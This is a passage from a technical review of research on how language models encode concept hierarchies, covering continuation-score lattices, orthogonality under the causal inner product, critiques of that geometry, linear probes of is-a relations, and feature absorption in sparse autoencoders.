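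One representation lies below another if it gives no continuation a higher score. The meet of two representations takes the lower score for each continuation, and the join takes the higher one. These operations produce a lattice whatever the scores are, so the lattice's existence is again not evidence about the model. The lattice is also distributive, unlike the concept lattice of the four animals. The meet of two representations need not correspond to any actual text.

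Liu and colleagues test whether the order matches meaning. In practice neither of two texts lies exactly below the other, so they check which text is closer to the meet of the two. They measure the distance between two representations as the average absolute difference between the logarithms of their scores. For sentences, their rule is that u entails v if M_v is closer to the meet than M_u is.

The meet turns out to play no part in the result. The logarithm of the minimum is never above log M_u, so the distance from M_u to the meet is the average of log M_u minus the average of log min(M_u, M_v). The same holds for M_v, and since the experiments use the same pooled continuations for both distances, the minimum cancels:

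distance for u − distance for v = average log M_u − average log M_v.

The test therefore picks the sentence that makes the pooled continuations more likely on average. It can work without the model representing any meets.

The method correctly identified which sentence entailed the other 15.7 percentage points more often than chance on entailment pairs from a standard collection. It also did 9.3 points better than a baseline that used the likelihoods of the sentences themselves. A longer sentence gives a model more information, so always choosing the longer one would have been another useful baseline.

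For words, Liu and colleagues score whole passages containing the word, taken from Wikipedia articles. Across models, these scores correctly identified the more general word in 63 to 68% of 166 WordNet pairs. All the pairs come from 14 chains, such as "puppy, dog, canine, carnivore, predator, animal, organism", so the test contains no pairs of siblings or unrelated words, and the meet of every pair is the narrower word. If both distances use the same passages, the minimum cancels here too, and the word that makes the passages more likely counts as the more general one. A common word has an advantage in any passage, but the only baseline was chance. Liu and colleagues also note that the recovered order almost never contains a cycle. If every comparison used the same passages, each word would have a single average score, and cycles would be impossible.

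The order runs in opposite directions for sentences and words. A more specific sentence should be higher because it has more consequences. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" implies everything that "A dog is barking" does, and more. A more specific word should be lower because it fits fewer passages. "Animal" can replace "dog" in "The dog is barking", but "dog" cannot always replace "animal". The directions differ because consequences behave like a concept's attributes, while the passages that suit a word behave like its members, and narrower concepts have more attributes but fewer members. The direction for words also depends on how they are used. "Any dog is an animal" stays true if "German Shepherd" replaces "dog", but not if "organism" does. Liu and colleagues infer from their results that sentences about particular dogs are more common than sentences about all dogs.

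Later work found the same dependence on how people write. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a theory that writers avoid redundancy. Under this theory, someone who has just written "I have two cats" should not add "I have a cat", so an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation. Sentence probabilities from models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 could be used to detect entailment on several broad datasets, but entailed sentences were more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The predicted direction held for sentences that tested "and" and "or".

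The reason may be that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six kinds of text, Merrill and colleagues found that the preceding five sentences entailed between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences, compared with a few in 100,000 for a writer who avoids redundancy. Probabilities therefore carry information about entailment, but labelled examples are needed to learn which way to read it. Probes of internal vectors also have a problem with direction. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) concludes that models favour the relation from the general word to the specific one over the reverse.

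*The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) develops the mathematics of continuations further. It orders texts by which extends which and attaches a model's probabilities to the extensions. The beginnings of any text form a chain, so this order is a tree. "A dog" and "A puppy" are incomparable because neither extends the other, so the order does not supply a hierarchy of concepts.

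### Why predictions leave the layout open

When BERT completes sentences about Belgium with both "French" and "German", it has the information for two cells of the table and uses it in its output. A probe of hidden states cannot show by itself that the model uses the information. But correct predictions don't require the vector for "Belgium" to lie in a half-space for either language, because the layers between the word and the prediction can compute the answer in other ways.

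Suppose a model places the sparrow at (1, 1), the bat at (−1, −1), the penguin at (1, −1) and the trout at (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two animals that fly from the two that don't, because the midpoint of each pair is the origin. But the product of the two coordinates is positive for exactly the animals that fly, and a small network can compute this. The model could answer every question about flying correctly, and its predictions would yield the right lattice, even though "flies" has no attribute direction at that layer.

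The poor results of the distance baseline don't settle the matter either, because an object can be on the right side of an attribute's boundary and still be far from the vector of the attribute's name. One could connect the two approaches by building one table from a model's predictions and another from half-spaces in the same model, then comparing them cell by cell. Neither lattice paper includes this comparison.

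Even at the last layer, a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its vectors. The paired linear maps that Xiong adopts from Park and colleagues can change these angles without changing any probability. Half-spaces are preserved because the attribute directions can be adjusted to keep every projection the same. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have the same concept lattice but differ in which attributes are perpendicular.

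## Does orthogonality between vectors reveal a hierarchy of concepts?

A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its vectors, so a right angle is meaningful only after someone chooses how to measure angles. Park et al. choose a measure and derive how a hierarchy should appear under it. For example, because mammals are a kind of animal, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Their measurements on Gemma and Llama agree with this prediction, but two other groups dispute what the agreement means. One found similar right angles for categories of random words, and the other derived such angles from how often words appear near each other.

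### An inner product chosen for its right angles

Park et al. study the unembedding vectors of single tokens. They measure angles with the causal inner product, which makes freely varying concepts perpendicular, and estimate it by whitening these vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean(γ)), with the mean and covariance taken over the whole vocabulary.

After whitening, the token vectors have a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction. Whitening can change the angles between vectors a great deal. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and standard deviations of 4 and 1. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 4, so the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), which are 28° apart, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

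Park et al. make a matching change to the context vectors, which leaves all probabilities unchanged. This lets them treat contexts and tokens as points in one space, where the same vector can shift a context towards a concept and separate tokens that have that concept from the rest.

### How an attribute gets a vector with a length

Moving a context along a concept's direction should not change other concepts that can vary independently of that concept. For hierarchies, Park et al. also require that moving towards "animal" not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. Otherwise the direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

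This condition restricts the tokens' projections on the animal direction to two values. Adding a vector ℓ to the context changes the log-odds between two tokens by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For "dog" and "owl", both animals, the change must be zero, so they have the same projection. The same holds for any two tokens that are not animals. For an animal and a non-animal, the change must be positive, so animals have the higher projection. A suitable choice of origin makes the lower value zero and the higher value some b > 0.

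Park et al. give ℓ(animal), the vector for "animal", the length b. Its inner product is then b² with every animal token and zero with every other token. They expect the inner products in a trained model to be close to these two values, though not exactly equal to them.

Three tokens in a plane are enough for an exact example. Let "dog" be at (2, 2), "owl" at (2, −2) and "stone" at (0, 0). The table gives the inner products.

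| | vector | dog | owl | stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| mammal | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | (2, −2) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Each vector has the same inner product with all its members, equal to its squared length, and zero with everything else.

### Why the parent is perpendicular to the difference

In the example, ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to ℓ(animal). The parent and child vectors are not perpendicular to each other, since their inner product is 4.

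The general argument starts from the fact that "dog" and "owl" project equally on ℓ(animal). This vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two tokens, and to the difference between any mammal and any other animal. The vector ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) shifts the odds between mammals and other animals. Under the causal inner product, a vector that shifts the odds between two groups points the same way as the differences between their tokens. Here both point along the second coordinate, so ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal). This last step depends on the choice of inner product, and Park et al. report that the right angles disappear in Gemma if they centre the vectors but do not whiten them.

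Because of the right angle, moving the context vector along ℓ(animal) makes both animals more likely without changing the odds between them. At the context vector (0, 0), the softmax gives all three tokens a probability of one third. Adding (0.5, 0), a quarter of ℓ(animal), gives "dog" and "owl" 42% each and "stone" 16%. Adding (0, 0.5) instead gives "dog" 67%, "owl" 9% and "stone" 24%.

ℓ(animal) is also perpendicular to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal), because it is perpendicular to both ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal) and ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal). Successive refinements are perpendicular to each other too. For example, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog". By Pythagoras' theorem, concepts further down the hierarchy have longer vectors.

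### Categories as polytopes

For a set of alternatives such as {mammal, bird, fish}, Park et al. take the convex hull of the vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. This is a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. If the model can produce every possible distribution over the alternatives, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. The model could not produce every distribution if the three vectors lay on one line, because any movement along that line that made "fish" more likely would also change the odds between "mammal" and "bird".

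ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to every edge of the triangle, since each edge is a difference between two kinds of animal. A hierarchy then consists of small polytopes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, one for each level of choice.

### The measurements on Gemma and Llama

Park et al. tested this mainly on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They took every WordNet synset with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb forms and capitalised versions. This gave 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They found each concept's vector using a variant of Fisher's linear discriminant.

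Park et al. first fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Centring alone explains the average for random words, because it makes the average projection of the whole vocabulary zero. The average for held-out words is real evidence, because it fell to about 0 when they shuffled the vectors among the tokens.

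They also added the vector for a contrast between two concepts to the context and recorded how the log-odds changed for that contrast and for another at least one level below it in the hierarchy. The table gives means and standard deviations over pairs of tokens.

| Vector added | Change in this contrast | Lower contrast | Change in lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
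| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The lower contrasts hardly change on average, but individual pairs do. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by 3.4, whereas an exact representation would not change them. At the last layer, the change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between the two tokens' vectors, so the table measures the same projections in another way and doesn't draw on text that the model produced. For this table, Park et al. used vectors fitted to all the words, with none held out.

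The cosines between concept vectors broadly follow distances in WordNet, and siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" are fairly similar. Park et al. say that their theory predicts this because both vectors contain ℓ(animal). This does not follow in general, since both vectors in the example above contain (2, 0) but are perpendicular because their remaining parts point in opposite directions. The exact theory requires the bird words to project to zero on ℓ(mammal), so a vector that points towards them must be perpendicular to ℓ(mammal). The similarity of siblings vanishes when the vectors are shuffled, so it probably does reflect the hierarchy, but it looks more like a departure from the exact theory than a confirmation of it.

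To test the main prediction, Park et al. computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosine was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy.

### Right angles among nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Using the code of Park et al., they replaced the animal categories with three other inputs:

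- Emotion words, which ChatGPT had sorted into groups such as joy and sadness. The joy words centred on zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect opposites to lie on the negative side.
- Five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. The plots showed right angles and a simplex like those for animals.
- Random, untrained unembedding vectors with the original animal words. The right angles and polytopes appeared again.

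The emotion result is the weakest of the three objections. Under Park et al.'s definition, words not about sadness should project to zero on the sadness vector, whether they are about joy or furniture. The contrast ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness) represents the opposition, and moving along that vector makes joy words more likely and sadness words less likely. However, Golechha et al. are right that the sadness vector alone gives no indication that joy is the opposite of sadness.

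To explain the other two results, they consider a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, where whitening can make all tokens perpendicular. Take six tokens a to f with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a alone is a "lant", a kind of blegg. If the vector for a category is the average of its members, then:

- ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, with squared length 3/9 = 1/3
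- ℓ(lant) = a, and ℓ(blegg)·ℓ(lant) = 1/3

ℓ(blegg) is therefore perpendicular to ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg), although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues print the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which gives −2 instead of 0. Their conclusion survives the correction.)

Gemma has many more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for n = 2,048, so unrelated tokens will still be nearly perpendicular. Likewise, a few random points in so many dimensions almost always form a simplex, a kind of polytope, just as three random points in a room form a triangle.

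The words cluster tightly at the corners of the animal polytope, but Park et al. fitted the vectors in that plot to the same words it shows. With 2,048 dimensions, such a fit works for almost any 100 words, so only a test on held-out words can show that a category has its own direction.

### Which controls answer the objection

Park et al. do not seem to have published a direct reply. Golechha and colleagues were responding to the 2024 workshop version, whose abstract mentions only Gemma. The ICLR version has several controls relevant to the question, some much stronger than others.

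In one control, Park et al. replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine was then far from zero, and they infer that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. This is correct, but the control is easy to pass. The difference between child c and parent p contains the parent with a minus sign, so any unrelated pair of similar length gives a strongly negative cosine. For example, if p and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then p·(c − p) = −1, the length of c − p is √2, and the cosine is −0.71. The cosine is zero only when parent and child overlap enough that p·c = p·p.

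Nested word lists produce this overlap, as with the bleggs. Park et al. also found that the cosine for true parents and children remained near zero with shuffled vectors. They derive this in an appendix from the fact that the child's words are a subset of the parent's. So the first version of their measurement cannot distinguish a semantic hierarchy from an arbitrary one.

They therefore repeated the experiment with an independently chosen 70% of each concept's words, so that the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2.

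We can reproduce the second number by assuming that a parent has 300 words, its child has 100 of them, and the token vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The samples then contain 210 and 70 words and share 49 on average.

- The inner product of the two averages is 49/(210 × 70) = 0.0033.
- The squared length of the parent's average is 1/210 = 0.0048.
- The squared length of the difference is 1/70 + 1/210 − 2 × 0.0033 = 0.0124.

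The cosine is (0.0033 − 0.0048)/√(0.0048 × 0.0124) ≈ −0.19. It is negative because the parent's average includes the peculiarities of its 210 words, most of which are not in the child's sample. If all animal words also share a large common component, these peculiarities have little effect and the cosine returns to nearly zero.

The 70% test therefore separates real categories from random ones, and the post by Golechha and colleagues doesn't discuss it. But the test mainly detects that the words in a category share a component, which was already clear from the held-out words. Right angles are weaker evidence of a hierarchy than they seem. If a parent's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and its children divide those words among them, then the differences between children and parent sum to zero when weighted by the children's sizes. The weighted average of those differences' inner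 products with the parent is therefore exactly zero, whatever the vectors are.

The cosines for individual children could still be far from zero. If two children have the same number of words and average (3, 1) and (1, −1), the parent's average is (2, 0), and its cosines with the child-minus-parent differences are +0.71 and −0.71. The near-zero cosine for each of Gemma's children is a real finding, though the fitting method also helps produce it, since it favors directions on which all of the parent's words project equally. Here it would favor the direction (1, −1), on which both children have the same projection.

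### Deriving the geometry from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry reflects meaning but attribute it to a simpler cause, word co-occurrence. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", after adjusting for how common each word is.

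Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. Nava and Wyart use the score

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

The score is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.4 if they appear together one and a half times as often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, produces vectors whose inner products approximate these scores. Any pattern in M therefore reappears in the vectors.

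Nava and Wyart then assume that M is positive, depends only on the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, and falls as that number grows. In their data, the average score falls roughly exponentially with distance. In a simple example, "organism" is above "plant" and "animal", "plant" is above "flower" and "tree", and "animal" is above "bird" and "fish". The score is 1 for a word with itself and halves with every step.

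The main axes along which the word vectors vary are the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word such that multiplying by M only rescales the list, and the rescaling factor, its eigenvalue, measures how much variation the axis carries. Try +1 for "plant", "flower" and "tree", −1 for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and 0 for "organism":

- For "plant", multiplying by M gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 1.5.
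- For "flower" it gives 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 1.5.
- For "organism" the two sides cancel and leave 0.

By symmetry, the animal side gives −1.5, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. The list with +1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 elsewhere is another, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and so is the corresponding list for "bird" and "fish". The largest eigenvalue, about 2.64, belongs to a list of positive numbers that depend only on a word's level. The axes therefore separate plants from animals before they separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

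Nava and Wyart prove this for all full binary trees. Swapping the two branches below a node changes no distances, so the eigenvectors can be chosen either to depend only on level or to have opposite signs on the two branches of a single node. To establish the order, they show that the matrix describing splits at a lower node is a corner of the matrix for a higher node. The largest eigenvalue of a corner never exceeds that of the whole matrix, so the leading coarse split carries at least as much variation as the leading finer ones.

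To test the prediction, they sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each top concept, and compared the leading axes of the word vectors with the predicted ones. Word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the prediction clearly better than vectors with shuffled labels. This match is better evidence of a hierarchy than the right angles are, because the test uses the vectors of single words and no nested lists, so the blegg effect cannot arise.

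They also built artificial vectors from the fitted decay curve alone, without a language model, and ran the 70% test of Park et al. on them. The cosines between parents and child-parent differences were close to zero, though not exactly zero even without noise. A hierarchy in the word counts is therefore enough to produce these near-right angles, whether or not a model uses that hierarchy to compute anything.

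Unlike the objection of Golechha and colleagues, Nava and Wyart's account implies that the geometry contains information about the hierarchy, because the text does. But the geometry doesn't show that the model relies on right angles to keep concepts apart, or that the relation between them is "is-a". The derivation would work just as well for a tree of topics, such as sport, football and goalkeeper, if words closer in that tree appeared together more often. Distance in a tree is also symmetric. The assumed score is the same for "bird" and its sibling "fish" as for "bird" and its superconcept "organism", because both pairs are two steps apart.

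The theory covers word2vec but not transformer training, as Nava and Wyart acknowledge, so the match with Gemma doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry has the same cause. They also excluded candidate words with several senses. One could test whether the cause is the same by training models on text in which co-occurrence counts and is-a relations imply different trees.

### Joins by lookup, and no formula for meets

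Neither study tests concepts with several parents, the ones that give rise to nontrivial meets. When a WordNet concept has more than one parent, Park et al. use only one. Nava and Wyart keep a single parent for each concept, which turns WordNet into a tree.

In a tree with exact vectors, the right angles would help to find joins. The vector p of every superconcept of "mammal" satisfies p·ℓ(mammal) = p·p, and the same holds for "bird" with ℓ(bird). The join is the lowest concept above both, so it has the longest vector of those that satisfy both equations. One could find it by searching a list of known concepts, but could not compute it from ℓ(mammal) and ℓ(bird) alone. The natural way to combine the two vectors is to divide each by its squared length and add the results. This sum has an inner product of 1 with the vectors for mammals and birds and 0 with those for fish, so it represents the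 union, "mammal or bird", rather than the join.

The meet of "pet" and "carnivore" is "carnivorous pet". Cats are both, rabbits are only pets, and wolves are only carnivores. If "carnivorous pet" has a vector m, orthogonality requires m·ℓ(pet) to equal the squared length of ℓ(pet), and m·ℓ(carnivore) to equal the squared length of ℓ(carnivore). These two equations are far too few to determine the 2,048 coordinates of m.

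No weighted sum of ℓ(pet) and ℓ(carnivore) can represent their meet, "carnivorous pet", either. Let P and C be the squared lengths of the two vectors. The inner product of s·ℓ(pet) + t·ℓ(carnivore) is sP with "rabbit", tC with "wolf" and sP + tC with "cat". Rabbits and wolves are not carnivorous pets, so the first two products must be zero, which means s and t must be zero. But then the product with "cat" is also zero, even though a cat is a carnivorous pet. The vector for the meet must therefore have a component outside the span of ℓ(pet) and ℓ(carnivore).

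One could fit such a vector to a list of carnivorous pets, but writing the list requires working out the meet first. It is easier to find the members by checking which words pass the thresholds on both ℓ(pet) and ℓ(carnivore). "Cat" passes both, while "rabbit" fails on ℓ(carnivore) and "wolf" fails on ℓ(pet). Xiong uses this overlap of half-spaces, which works whether or not the vectors are perpendicular.

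## How have is-a relations been probed inside language models?

Park et al. and Nava and Wyart studied the vectors of single words, mostly at the end of the network. But many names have several tokens, and most of a model's computation happens in earlier layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) searched for hierarchies in these names and layers. They found that linear maps can often recover a concept's parent from its hidden state, and that editing the hidden state often changes the parent the model outputs. However, they tested one step of the hierarchy at a time, and steps that are each correct don't always form an order when combined.

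### A linear map for each level

Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, treats "Japan is part of Eastern Asia" and "Eastern Asia is part of Asia" as two different relations because they connect different levels. Each relation has its own linear map from the child's hidden state s to the parent's hidden state o at a later layer:

o ≈ Ws + b

The vector s comes from the last token of the child's name, and o is the average over the tokens of the parent's name. In Llama 3.1 8B, they take s from layer 12 and o from layer 21. They fit each map on only eight examples. For each example they calculate the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians.

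To classify a name, they run the map backwards by applying an approximate inverse of W to o − b. This gives a direction in the space of child vectors, so the direction for "bird" should point towards the hidden states of sparrows and penguins. They assign a new name to the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the name's hidden state.

An exact inverse of W would amplify noise. If W shrinks a coordinate to 1% of its size, the inverse multiplies any error in that coordinate by 100. Sakata and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest directions of W. Results were best with roughly 150 to 250 directions, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that information about the hierarchy occupies a fairly small subspace. Results may also peak in this range partly because keeping more directions lets in too much noise from the eight examples.

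### How well the maps generalise

The data cover locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly as multiple-choice questions. They trained and tested the maps on different top-level branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The inverse map can still produce a direction for a parent that was not in the training data, such as "Japan", because it needs only the hidden states of the parent's name.

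They also tested whether the model uses these directions. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the hidden states of "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. One baseline uses the average hidden state of a parent's children as its direction. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. It was trained on some of the test data because it cannot predict labels it has never seen.

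| | locations | topics | persons | organisations | organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaging | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy, SVM | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, linear hierarchical encoding | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Interventions, averaging | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Interventions, SVM | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
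| Interventions, linear hierarchical encoding | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Linear hierarchical encoding did best in every column. The scores average over steps of very different difficulty, since there are only five continents to choose from but over 200 countries. Sakata and colleagues selected the layers and the number of directions that gave the best results, so the scores may be slightly too high.

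How often interventions work depends on the model and the prompt. On organisms that all four tested models classified correctly, the maps for Qwen3 14B found the right parent 80% of the time, but only 12% of interventions worked. For Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the multiple-choice prompt with plain sentences raised the success rate on locations from 62% to 83%.

Maps fitted on one domain often find the right parents in another, but interventions that use these maps succeed much less often in the new domain. A direction can therefore identify a parent even when the model does not use that direction to predict it.

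Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They used persistent homology, which summarises how clusters and loops appear in a cloud of points as balls around the points grow. On average, the summaries of two hierarchical domains were 1.88 apart, while the summaries of a hierarchical domain and of nouns from ordinary text were 4.87 apart. The comparison is uneven because the hierarchy points had gone through the inverse map and had length 1, while the noun points were hidden states taken directly from the model.

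The data and method also limit what the results show about lattices. The relation between locations is part-of, which does not pass attributes down as is-a does. For example, Osaka is part of Japan but does not have Japan's population. Every entry has a single parent, and the method always picks exactly one, so it cannot place "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal".

The steps can also contradict one another. For "dolphin", the maps correctly predicted "Cetacea" but put Cetacea under "fish". For the Chinese city of Leping, they predicted India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. If each of the three steps from a city to its continent were right 68% of the time, independently of the others, only 31% of the chains would be entirely correct. An intervention could test whether the levels are consistent in the model itself, for example by editing the model to move Osaka from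 Japan to Germany and checking whether it also puts Osaka in Europe.

### Correct pairs need not form an order

Early tests of is-a relations in BERT left the superconcept blank, as in "A sparrow is a ___". *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* reports that Ettinger (2020) found that BERT filled such blanks reliably.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that trained probes on pairs of words. In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to recognise is-a pairs in BERT's hidden states. Its accuracy was above 90% when the narrower word had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The probe had apparently learned more about particular words than about the relation. In 2021, Limisiewicz and Mareček used about 20 dimensions of BERT's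 space to predict the depth of words in WordNet and the distances between them, though only for words in the same sentence.

None of this shows that the predicted relations are transitive, as an order must be. Whenever "A in B" and "B in C" hold, "A in C" should hold too. Without transitivity, a join has no clear meaning, because the join of two concepts must lie below all their other common superconcepts.

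A probe can classify most is-a pairs correctly and still violate transitivity. Suppose it accepts a pair whenever the angle between the two vectors is at most 45°. If "sparrow", "bird" and "animal" are at 0°, 40° and 80°, it accepts that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird is an animal, but rejects that a sparrow is an animal. A probe that measured only how general each word is, and put every word under all the more general ones, would be transitive but would wrongly put "sparrow" under "fish".

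An order derived from a table of crosses avoids both problems. It is transitive even if the crosses are wrong, and siblings stay incomparable when neither has all of the other's attributes. Testing for transitivity is informative only for scores that don't guarantee it, such as those of pair probes or Xiong's graded inclusion score.

In 2022, Lin and Ng tested whether BERT treats is-a relations as transitive, using about 4,000 pairs. When their probe recognised both short steps (A is a B, and B is a C), it also recognised the long step (A is a C) in about 80% of cases. To tell whether the answers depend on one another, we would have to compare this figure with how often the probe recognised long steps in general. If that rate was also 80%, recognising the short steps made no difference.

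Another problem, raised by Cao and colleagues, is that Lin and Ng's training data contained both direct and indirect pairs, so the probe could learn transitivity from examples. A stricter test would train on direct pairs only. Cao and colleagues studied six relations in causal, masked and diffusion language models, using over 6.8 million examples. They found that the properties of asymmetric relations, such as is-a, are "only moderately well encoded", though better than those of symmetric relations such as synonymy.

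One can also test whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, without checking them against correct answers. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) applied this test to a leading model trained to recognise synonyms and is-a pairs. The model's predictions violated transitivity in every language tested.

### Features that take over from other features

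All these probes need labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders instead learn features from hidden states alone. For a hidden state x, unit i of the standard type has the activation

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Each unit also has an output vector. Multiplying each output vector by its unit's activation and adding up the results should give back x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, so that only a few units are active at a time.

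A unit is active exactly when wᵢ·x is greater than −bᵢ. It therefore has an attribute direction, wᵢ, and a threshold, −bᵢ, as in the lattice hypothesis, except that no one specifies the attribute in advance.

Larger autoencoders often divide a general feature into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had one unit for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because the two units together still cover the general feature.

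Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder for the same model, unit 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Unit 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its output vector points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as that of unit 6510. But it is about five times as active on "short" as unit 6510 usually is on other tokens that start with "S", so it adds about as much of this feature as unit 6510 normally would.

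Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off unit 1085 lowered the right answer's score far more than switching off any other unit, but it made little difference once they had removed the unit's "starts with S" component. Unit 1085, the specific unit, had taken over the general unit's role for this word.

The penalty on activations explains why. Let p and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". A word such as "sand" then has the hidden state p, and "short" has p + c. If all output vectors have length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the activations, there are two ways to reconstruct "short" perfectly:

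- Two units, p and c, each with an activation of 1, cost 2.
- One unit with the output vector (p + c)/√2 and an activation of √2 costs 1.41.

The second solution is more efficient, but the general unit must not activate on "short". It can avoid this by reading the hidden state along p − c, which gives 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Its half-space then excludes "short", even though that word belongs to the attribute.

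Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder recovered four artificial features perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) similarly reports that, on other artificial data, ordinary autoencoders can learn the true features under favourable conditions but tend to fail through splitting or absorption when the features form a hierarchy.

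A stronger penalty can also erase the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into "fruit". Suppose k children of one parent are active together, each active unit costs λ, and each child differs from the parent by a perpendicular vector of length α. Using a unit for each child costs kλ. Using only the parent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

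λ > α²k/(k − 1),

which is the boundary that Zhang and colleagues derive. For k = 3 and α = 0.5, it is 0.375. On artificial data, the boundary predicted the actual change to within 15% in all 30 settings they tried.

### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Several groups have tried to prevent absorption by building a hierarchy into the autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, contain nested sets of units. The smallest set has to reconstruct the input by itself, which encourages it to learn general features. Also in 2025, Muchane and colleagues gave each general unit its own small autoencoder for more specific features.

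Other methods look for a parent unit that is active whenever its child is. This condition is too weak alone, since a unit that is active on every input would count as a parent of all the others. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) therefore add a condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction. They report that their autoencoder learns many more parent-child pairs than earlier autoencoders do. However, it learns trees, in which a concept cannot have two parents.

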